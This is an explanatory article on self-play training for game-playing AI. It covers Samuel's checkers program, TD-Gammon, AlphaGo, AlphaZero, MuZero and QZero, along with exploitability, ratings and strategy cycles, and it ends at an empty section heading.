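# Self-play training for game-playing AI: how agents improve by playing themselves, and how many games it takes

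## What is self-play, and how are games and playing strength counted?

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against copies of itself, its own past versions or other programs that train alongside it. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a score rather than by a list of correct answers. A checkers program at IBM learned partly through self-play in the 1950s, and a backgammon program used it to come close to the world's best players in the 1990s. Over the past decade self-play has helped produce programs stronger than the best humans at Go, chess and several forms of poker. It needs only the rules, a computer and a great many games, so a program can learn without expert games to study or a strong opponent to play.

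### The training loop

Training starts with a simulator, a program that sets up the opening position, lists the legal moves, carries out the chosen one and reports the result. A policy, today almost always a neural network, chooses each move by assigning a probability to every possible action and drawing from those probabilities. In the simplest form of self-play, one network moves for every player in turn. When the game ends, each side receives a reward, such as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that moves from won games become a little more likely and moves from lost games a little less. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats thousands or millions of times.

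A single reward at the end of a sixty-move game doesn't show which moves earned it. Most systems therefore also train a value estimate, which predicts the final result from the current position. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the estimate at move 20 is +0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. If that side wins, the result is 0.8 above the estimate, and a type of learning rule called policy gradient makes the moves played from there more likely, in proportion to that difference. If it loses, the result is 1.2 below the estimate, so the rule makes a larger correction and those moves become less likely. A win from a position already estimated near +1 changes the move probabilities very little.

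The opponent in this loop gets better whenever the learner does, because the two are the same network. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whatever moves they try, so the results carry almost no information about which moves were better. The same is true against an opponent that always loses. Against a copy of itself, a program wins about half the time, so small improvements show up in the score. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the effect as a natural curriculum in which opponents match each other in skill, though it also carries the risk of cycling, in which a program forgets how to beat its own earlier versions.

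Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, tested the curriculum idea on a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. One program trained against its current self, another against saved copies from earlier in its own training, and a third only against a hand-written bot called Smart. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies of Smart, where an average player would win 25%. The program trained on its current self won 43.5%, the one trained on old copies 40.6%, and the one trained on Smart 37.8%. Oddly, training against Smart was the worst of the three preparations for playing Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed bot steers every game into the same few kinds of position.

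This result is tentative because each figure comes from a single training run, and a three-point gap between two samples of 1,000 games could be due to chance. The comparison with Smart-only training is also confounded by the amount of data. The network learned from the decisions of all four seats in self-play but only one seat against the bot, so Smart-only training provided roughly a quarter as much data for the same number of games.

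### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Most of the theory of self-play concerns two-player zero-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, because both players can gain at once. In the version that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, two suspects serve two years each if both lie and seven years each if both confess. Games also differ in whether they contain hidden information, meaning facts that one player knows and another does not. Go has no hidden information, but poker players hold private cards and must sometimes bluff.

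Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the remaining ideas in full. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who has noticed the habit can work out what each reply earns:

| Reply | Wins | Loses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

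Paper is the best response to the rock-heavy player, meaning the strategy that scores highest against that fixed opponent. Mixing moves cannot score higher, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors each earn. Rock-paper-scissors is a fair game, so its value (what each side earns when both play perfectly) is zero. A player's exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game, which is 0.3 for the rock-heavy player.

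Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, every reply wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time, so no reply averages more than zero and the exploitability is 0. When both players use the even mix, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average against any opponent.

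That guarantee only protects against losing on average. The even mix averages 0 against the rock-heavy player, while always playing paper averages 0.3 a game. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because scissors beats it every time. A program trained only to beat its current opponent can therefore become easier to beat than that opponent.

In poker the two seats are not equally good, so the general definition compares a strategy with what each seat is worth. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the loss in seat *i* as

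δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)),

where πᵢ is the policy, b(πᵢ) the best response to it, vᵢ the average payoff to seat *i*, and vᵢ* the value of the game for that seat. Exploitability is the average of δᵢ over the players. If both players in the example use the 50–30–20 mix, each loses 0.3 to a best response, and the average is again 0.3.

Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible games. This is barely feasible for two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Researchers instead approximate a best response by freezing the program under test and training a second program only to beat it. Timbers and colleagues checked this method against the exact answer in Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. Their neural-network adversary won 86% of what a perfect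 one would win from a player that moves at random. The method gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is, since the adversary may miss weaknesses that exist. The same limit applies to the results in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which reports on a Liar's Poker program named Solly. Adversaries won about 1.0 per round from a version with only 10,000 steps of training, and steadily less from later versions. Self-play probably did make Solly harder to exploit, but it is unknown how much a better adversary would have won.

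### Ratings

Exploitability concerns the worst opponent. For performance against the opponents a player actually meets, the usual measure is an Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The winner of a game takes points from the loser, more of them after an upset, until differences in rating predict results. A player rated *d* points above another should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

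points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76%, and one of 400 points 91%. Only differences mean anything, so a rating from a pool made up of one program's successive versions says nothing about human strength until some of them have played rated humans.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to match players on Xbox, stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty around that estimate. The estimate changes faster for newcomers than for veterans. TrueSkill also handles teams and games with more than two sides, which Elo's formula was not designed for, so it appears in research on team video games. Its scale differs from Elo's (newcomers start at 25 by default), so the meaning of a 200-point gap in Elo does not carry over.

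Both systems place every player on a single scale, which does not work for some games. Suppose one bot always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three end up with equal ratings. Those ratings predict an even contest in every pairing, when in fact one bot is certain to win. Timbers and colleagues found a less artificial case in Leduc poker. A program trained with a standard policy-gradient method for 100,000 games lost to a near-equilibrium player by a moderate 0.72 a game, but its exploitability was about 2.4 a game, slightly worse than that of a player who moves at random.

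### What a claim of strength covers

Reports of strong play use similar words for results backed by very different evidence. Beating earlier bots is the weakest evidence. Patwa's Big 2 program beat three hand-written opponents but never played a human, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed bots can reward brittle programs that exploit the bots' flaws. Beating amateurs is stronger evidence, but amateurs range from beginners to near-professionals.

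Most people take superhuman play to mean beating top professionals. The best-known example is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, a match Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play*. Five games are limited evidence, since two equal players would produce a score of 4–1 or better for a given side almost one time in five. The case for AlphaGo's superiority therefore also rests on its later win over Ke Jie.

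The claim that nobody can exploit a program is different, because it covers opponents the program has never played. Professionals may play a program for years without finding a weakness that an adversary trained to beat it finds. But Timbers and colleagues point out that an excellent chess program with one losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also asking how much training an adversary needs before it succeeds.

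### Games, steps, years and compute

The game count is the number of complete games played in training. It is the easiest unit to understand, but it is also the hardest to compare across games because they vary so much in length. Checkers games in the 1950s experiments averaged 68 moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that human backgammon games last about 50 to 60 moves, while games between two players who move at random can take several thousand. A single match of a real-time video game may involve thousands of decisions.

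Counting environment steps, or decision points, removes that difference. But the count doesn't show how many players' decisions the network learned from, which in Big 2 changed the amount of data from one game by a factor of four. Some authors also use "step" to mean one update of the network, which may use thousands of positions.

Developers of programs that play video games often report training in years of play, meaning the time the games would have taken at normal speed. A million 45-minute games come to about 86 years, although a simulator running thousands of copies in parallel may finish them in days. This figure shows how much more practice the program had than any human, but it is a poor guide to the cost of training.

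The compute used in self-play training is measured in processor-hours or arithmetic operations. It depends on the size of the network and on how much the program calculates before each move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, examines hundreds of positions to choose one move. Patwa's 320,000 games of Big 2, with a small network and no search, took between 7 and 13 hours on one laptop. The same number of games with a large network and heavy search could occupy a data centre.

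### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported the first well-known experiments with self-play in 1959. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility or control of certain squares. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, plus a fixed term for the number of pieces. It learned by finding good weights and replacing useless features.

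Samuel first tried to have the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three marks the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. During play, Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score that look-ahead gave a move later, and treated the difference as an error to correct. Sutton (1988) named this family of methods temporal-difference learning and credited Samuel's program with the earliest use of them.

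The first test ran for 28 games. Alpha won three of the first seven and six of the next seven. Amateurs who played it during the third set of seven found it "tricky but beatable". By the end, people were telling Samuel it was better than average, though its learning was erratic. After several repairs, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a second series of 28 against Beta. The program needed eight to ten hours of machine time to learn to outplay Samuel, who wrote it.

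Samuel's checkers program soon gained a reputation for being stronger than it was. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer's account, in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, shows that Nealey's tournament record did not support this claim and that he lost by blundering in a drawn position. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel gives a slightly different tally, with a draw in one hurried game against the champion, Walter Hellman, but agrees that the best humans were still ahead. The belief that checkers was solved nonetheless held back research on it for decades.

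### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied temporal-difference learning to backgammon in the early 1990s with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network's input was the number of checkers on each point of the board. Its output was an estimate of four possible results: a normal win or a double-value win (a gammon) for either side. TD-Gammon had no separate policy. After each roll of the dice the network scored the position that every legal move would lead to, and the program played the best one, for both sides. After each move Tesauro changed the weights *w* by

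w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k),

where Y(t) is the estimate at move *t*, α a small learning rate, ∇Y(k) the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at move *k*, and the sum runs over all moves so far. If the position looks better after the move than before it, the rule raises the earlier estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. On the last move the actual result replaces Y(t+1), and from there the truth works its way back through the estimates over many games.

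The network began with random weights, so its first games were aimless. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed checkers, protect its own and build blocking points. These ideas apply regardless of the rest of the board, and a simple weighted sum can express them. The network took tens of thousands of games to learn judgements that depend on context. For example, the 7 point is valuable early on as a block but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home. After 200,000 training games, a network given only the board position as input matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games.

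Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input of TD-Gammon 1.0, and later versions also searched two moves deep. Training grew from 300,000 games for version 1.0 to 800,000 for version 2.0 and 1.5 million for version 2.1, so the extra games explain only part of the rise in strength. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

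The result of forty games of backgammon depends a good deal on the dice, so analysis of individual moves is better evidence of playing strength. Robertie estimated that the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's top players, studied dozens of its games and judged its positional play better than his own, but found weaknesses in its technical endings. For three common opening rolls, TD-Gammon preferred a different move from the one experts had favoured for thirty years, and tournament players adopted its choice. In 1998 a later version, trained on more than 6 million games, lost to Malcolm Davis by 8 points over 100 games.

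Backgammon suited the method unusually well. Tesauro pointed out that the dice push play into positions the program would never have chosen, so the network trains on a wide range of positions even though it always plays the move it rates highest. The dice and the mostly forward movement of the checkers also ensure that even random games end, so the program always receives a reward. He warned that in games without dice, such as chess and Go, a program trained by self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself, unless its designers added some randomness.

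## How does a program improve by playing itself at Go or chess?

AlphaZero improves at Go and chess by training a neural network on games it plays against itself. The network guides a search, and the search chooses the moves. Unlike backgammon, Go and chess have no dice to keep the games varied, and playing them well requires looking ahead. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150, so a program can examine only a tiny sample of the possible continuations. It has to ignore most moves, and it has to stop most lines early and estimate who is winning. AlphaZero learns to do both from its own games.

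### The network and the search

The network receives the board as a stack of grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, now and over the last few moves. For a position *s* it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where θ stands for the network's weights, p is its policy, with one probability per move, and v is its value estimate for the player to move, between −1 and 1. Both are worthless at first, because the weights start out random. The program does know the rules, and it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

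Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a method Plaat dates to 2006, rather than playing straight from p. Chess programs traditionally tried to check every move to a certain depth. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples lines of play, returning often to promising ones and visiting the rest rarely or never. Early versions judged a position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. AlphaZero uses v instead.

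The search builds a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move. For every move *a* from a position *s*, it stores the network's probability P(s,a), the number of visits so far N(s,a), and the average value Q(s,a) of the positions it has reached through that move. One pass through the tree is a simulation. It starts at the root and, at each position, follows the move with the largest

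Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where the sum counts the visits to all moves from *s* and *c* is a constant. The Q part favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves that have a high network probability but few visits. When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. It then passes v back along the path and updates the averages, reversing the sign at the opponent's moves. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move.

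Take a position with three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. After 100 simulations the root of the tree might look like this, with *c* set to 1.25 and invented values for Q:

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.5 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

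The network gave B the highest probability, but A led to better positions and received twice as many visits as B. The values in the last column are about equal because each simulation goes to the move with the largest sum, and the extra visit then shrinks that move's bonus. The program converts the visit counts into new probabilities, π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and uses them to pick its move at random.

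### Why the search plays better than the network

The network's p comes from one evaluation of one position, while π rests on evaluations of hundreds of later positions. Suppose move B loses a rook three moves later. The network may miss this in the current position but still give a low value to the position after the loss, where the rook is already gone. The search reaches that position, passes the low value back to B and then tries other moves. Some simulations also reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner and no estimate is needed. The network can therefore be trained on the results of the search it guides.

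In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search strengthened AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Its network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. Taken literally, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search.

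The search also averages the values of the positions it explores, whereas traditional chess programs assume the best play by both sides and keep only the value at the end of that line. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging suits neural networks, which sometimes make large errors. A program that always follows the best-looking line tends to pick the most overrated position and carry its error into the evaluation of the current position. In an average over many positions, the errors tend to cancel. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

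### Training on the finished games

At the end of a game, the program stores every position with its search probabilities π and the result *z* (+1, 0 or −1) for the player to move. AlphaGo Zero kept its latest 500,000 games and trained on random batches of 2,048 positions from them. It resigned clearly lost games to save compute, but played a tenth of them to the end to check that it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

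Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from its targets:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network's value for the position in the table was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, so *z* is 1. The policy term is

−(0.6 × ln 0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 1.09.

This term is smallest when p equals π, and even then it would be 0.90, because π is spread over several moves. Reducing it pushes the network to raise A from 0.3 towards 0.6, and to lower B towards 0.3 and C towards 0.1. Next time, the search will start from roughly the conclusion that took 100 simulations to reach here, and it can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

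The value term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and reducing it pushes v up towards 1. A loss would have given (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and a stronger push down. If players win from 60 of 100 such positions and lose from the other 40, the upward and downward pushes cancel at 0.2, so v settles at the average result. The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant *c*, which is unrelated to the *c* in the search. This term discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its games.

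The policy target doesn't depend on who won. Under the policy-gradient rule, a player who chose B and won would become more likely to choose B again, even if B was a mistake that the opponent failed to exploit. With this target, the same game still moves probability from B to A, and its result affects only v.

After every 1,000 training steps in AlphaGo Zero, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and took over self-play only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty, but a slightly better one, with a 52% chance of winning each game, would fail about nine times in ten. AlphaZero has no such test and instead updates one network continually, always playing with the latest weights.

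### Keeping the games varied

Go has no dice to vary its games as backgammon does, so AlphaGo Zero's designers added randomness to its training games. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random, with probability proportional to how often its search had visited each one, so that games diverged early. After that, it played the most visited move.

They also mixed noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search:

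P(s,a) = 0.75 · p_a + 0.25 · η_a

Here η is a random list of probabilities that sum to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a setting of 0.03. Because the setting is so low, nearly all the weight lands on a few moves chosen at random. If a move with a network probability of 0.001 draws η = 0.4, its P jumps to about 0.10, and the search explores it. If the move is bad, its average value falls and the search turns to other moves. If it is good, the search visits it more often, and training then raises its probability for future games. AlphaZero uses a lower setting for games that usually have more legal moves, with 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi (Japanese chess) and 0.03 for Go.

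### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned from human games before it played itself. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. They then used a policy gradient to improve the network through games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

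A separate value network learned to predict the winner. When the team trained it on whole human games, it memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which cut the error on new positions to 0.234.

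This AlphaGo searched only during matches, so its policy network never learned from the search. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. The search worked better with the human-trained policy than with the stronger self-play policy. The team guessed that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

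AlphaGo Zero trained on the results of its own search, without any human games. It used one network for both policy and value and took only the stones on the board as input. After three hours of training, it tried to capture stones greedily, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

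After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Each side had two hours per game, as in the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero won every game, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to its opponent's 48. But the two programs differed in network design as well as in their use of human games. AlphaGo Zero's newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging policy and value into one network added about 600 more.

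In a cleaner comparison, the researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. The self-play program was beating this network within 24 hours, even though it predicted professionals' moves less accurately (49.0% against 54.3%). Imitation training rewards a network for choosing the move a human would choose, whether or not that move is good.

A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and Silver and Hassabis credit it with the victory over Ke Jie (*AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. So a program can become stronger than top professionals without learning from human games. It is less clear whether starting from human games made Master weaker, because Master also used hand-designed inputs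 and fast playouts to the end of the game.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, starting from random weights in each game. It predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games often end in draws. It also no longer rotates and reflects each position to get eight equivalent training examples, which works in Go but not in chess or shogi. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, at one minute per move. It won 28 and drew 72. The fixed time per move put Stockfish at a disadvantage, because it couldn't save time on easy moves to spend on hard ones.

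Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a longer test in 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware it used in championships. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its 57% score implies a lead of about 50 Elo points, half of what the 2017 match implied. AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

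In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps. AlphaGo Zero added rotated and reflected positions to its training data, and it used a new network for self-play only if that network won more than 55% of its games against the current best one. AlphaZero did neither, so neither method was essential to AlphaZero's strength.

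### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of the game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces all three uses of the rules with a neural network. One part of the network turns the current board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a move and produces the next hidden state and any reward. A third computes p and v from a hidden state, and the search then runs much as in AlphaZero.

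Training starts from a position in a stored game and feeds the model the next five moves played. At each step, it compares the predicted policy, value and reward with what the search and the game produced. The hidden state only has to lead to accurate predictions, so it doesn't need to resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although its network was smaller. At Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. MuZero still needs a simulator to play the training games and to list the legal moves at the root of each search. Unlike AlphaZero, it doesn't need one to simulate the moves it considers during a search, so the method extends to Atari video games, where the program sees only the screen.

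Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested directly how much search helps training, using the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same but replaced the search targets with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows and the network's own estimate for the next situation. The Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. With search, even six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for effective learning.

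### QZero: Go without a search

Q-learning has since produced a respectable Go player. In January 2026 Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, described QZero, which learns by self-play from random weights and never searches. Its one network outputs a value Q(s,a) for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The policy follows directly from those values:

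π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α).

The constant α, called the temperature, controls how random the play is. Liu and Wang set it to 0.081, on a scale where a win is worth at least 5 points, so a move rated 0.1 higher than another is about 3.4 times as likely. After each move the network adjusts Q(s,a) towards the target

y = r − Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) · [Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)],

where *r* is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and *s′* is the position that the opponent now faces. The minus sign after *r* is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. The −α log π part is entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the choice of moves spread out. It makes training more stable and keeps the program trying different moves, a job that AlphaZero's designers gave to the noise.

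The target needs only a position, a move, the next position and any reward, so the program can learn from games played by weaker versions of itself. QZero initially stored 300 million such moves, but Liu and Wang later cut this to 150 million because old data goes stale. A second, slowly changing copy of the network computes the targets so that they don't shift with every update.

Training was hardest at the start, when the targets came from random estimates. In three attempts, the network collapsed to giving every move the same value. Liu and Wang then added an "ignition" stage, in which the network learns from final results before it learns from its own estimates, and all three attempts with that stage worked.

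QZero ran on seven graphics cards (GPUs), one for playing games and six for training, while AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs just to generate its games. After five months, QZero settled at 5 dan on an online Go server, a strong amateur rank that Liu and Wang equate with an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's network without its search, which is rated about 2,200. Top professionals are rated around 3,600 to 3,800.

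QZero therefore shows that a program can learn good Go from scratch without search and on a small compute budget, but not that it can reach superhuman play without search. AlphaGo Zero's network is about 1,000 points stronger than QZero when neither uses search, but it also had far more compute, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. The *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment, which controlled for network size and amount of training, favoured search, though that game has no opposing player. Liu and Wang leave open which approach makes better use of compute. QZero was still improving steadily against its own earlier versions after five months, and they haven't tested it with search added at match time, which added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's strength.

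## Why can self-play go round in circles, and what do varied opponents change?

Self-play can go round in circles when beating the latest version of a program does not mean beating the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose version 1 always plays rock, and each new version trains until it does as well as possible against the one before it. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, yet version 4 is the same player as version 1.

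Ratings can hide this cycling. Suppose each version plays its favourite move 81% of the time and splits the rest evenly. It then scores 76% against its predecessor, a lead of 200 Elo points. If the developers rate each version only against the one before, version 10 ends up 1,800 points above version 1, even though a match between them would be even because both favour rock. Games against older versions would expose the problem early, since version 3 scores only 24% against version 1.

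### Skill and cycles

A game is non-transitive if A can beat B, and B can beat C, while A fails to beat C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play assumes the opposite, namely that a program which beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. They proved that any two-player zero-sum game with identical seats splits into a transitive part, which behaves like a rating, and a cyclic part:

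φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

Here φ(v, w) is the average payoff to player v against player w, and f(v) is v's average payoff against the whole pool of players. The remainder c(v, w) averages to zero for every player, so v's gains from it against some opponents equal its losses against others.

The table applies the formula to three invented bots, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. A averages 0.2 per game across the pool, and B and C each average −0.1, counting each bot's tie with itself.

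| Match | Payoff to the first bot | Skill part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| B against C | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| C against A | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

Bot A is the most skilful, but it loses to C because the cycle outweighs the difference in skill. The split between skill and cycle also depends on which bots are in the pool. If half the pool were copies of C, A and B would have equal ratings, even though A beats B heavily.

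Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a game that has only the cyclic part. Each player is a point in a disc, and the payoff to v against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The best response to an opponent on the rim is the point a quarter-turn clockwise. A program that always trains to beat its latest version therefore moves a quarter-turn at each step and beats its previous version by the largest possible margin, but after four steps it is back where it started. The centre is the equilibrium because it ties with every other point, but training against the latest version never leads there.

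### Spinning tops

Most games combine differences in skill with cycles of strategies that beat one another, and the mix affects how much variety training needs. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle, where players have many styles with different weaknesses. It narrows towards perfect play, and also towards the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

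In the idealised version, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. From the top down, the layers grow to a maximum size and then shrink.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that long cycles exist in many games. In Go, each player can spend the opening placing stones in one half of the board, in an order that encodes a number. Both players then look up the pair of numbers in a table fixed in advance, and the player listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any results, including ones that form a long cycle, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The same argument gives a cycle of at least 47 strategies for tic-tac-toe. Sensible players wouldn't use these strategies, but a learning program that starts from random play has to get past a great many weak ones.

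The proof doesn't show that the spinning top narrows, so the researchers also measured its shape. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, too many to count in full. For each game, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, with different search depths and random seeds, and included some that tried to lose. They played every pair against each other, computed a Nash equilibrium of the results, and put the players it used in the first cluster. They repeated this with the remaining players until none were left. Each cluster's size measures the top's width at that level. In Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, the largest clusters were at the middle levels.

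The evidence is more limited than the paper's title suggests. Go was tested only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The StarCraft II data came from 900 players that DeepMind's program AlphaStar produced in training, most of which had trained to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that these data show the shape of AlphaStar's training more than the shape of StarCraft itself. Two games also did not fit the pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing towards the top because the best play mixes very many strategies. Kuhn poker, a three-card toy game, gave a similar result.

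Records of human games give some independent support. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games from two online chess sites, with the most cycles among players rated 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both papers cover only strategies that people play, which leaves out most of the strategies that arise early in a program's training.

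If the hypothesis holds, a training pool has enough opponents when it contains an entire layer. Suppose a new strategy beats every member of such a pool. It can't belong to a lower layer, because those strategies lose to the whole pool. It can't belong to the same layer either, because it would then be in the pool and would have to beat itself. So it must come from a higher layer. The pool has to be as large as the layer, so it needs many opponents in the middle of the spinning top and few near its tip. A program that first imitates humans, or that searches before it moves, starts higher up and needs less variety.

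Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their tables of results. They began with a pool of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the pool on average. Small pools went round in circles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, the process reached the best strategies in almost every case. A pool of one was enough in a game with no cycles, but no pool was large enough in the disc game. Finding the critical size for a real game would require searching its whole tree of positions, which would be enough to solve the game directly.

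### Pools of past versions

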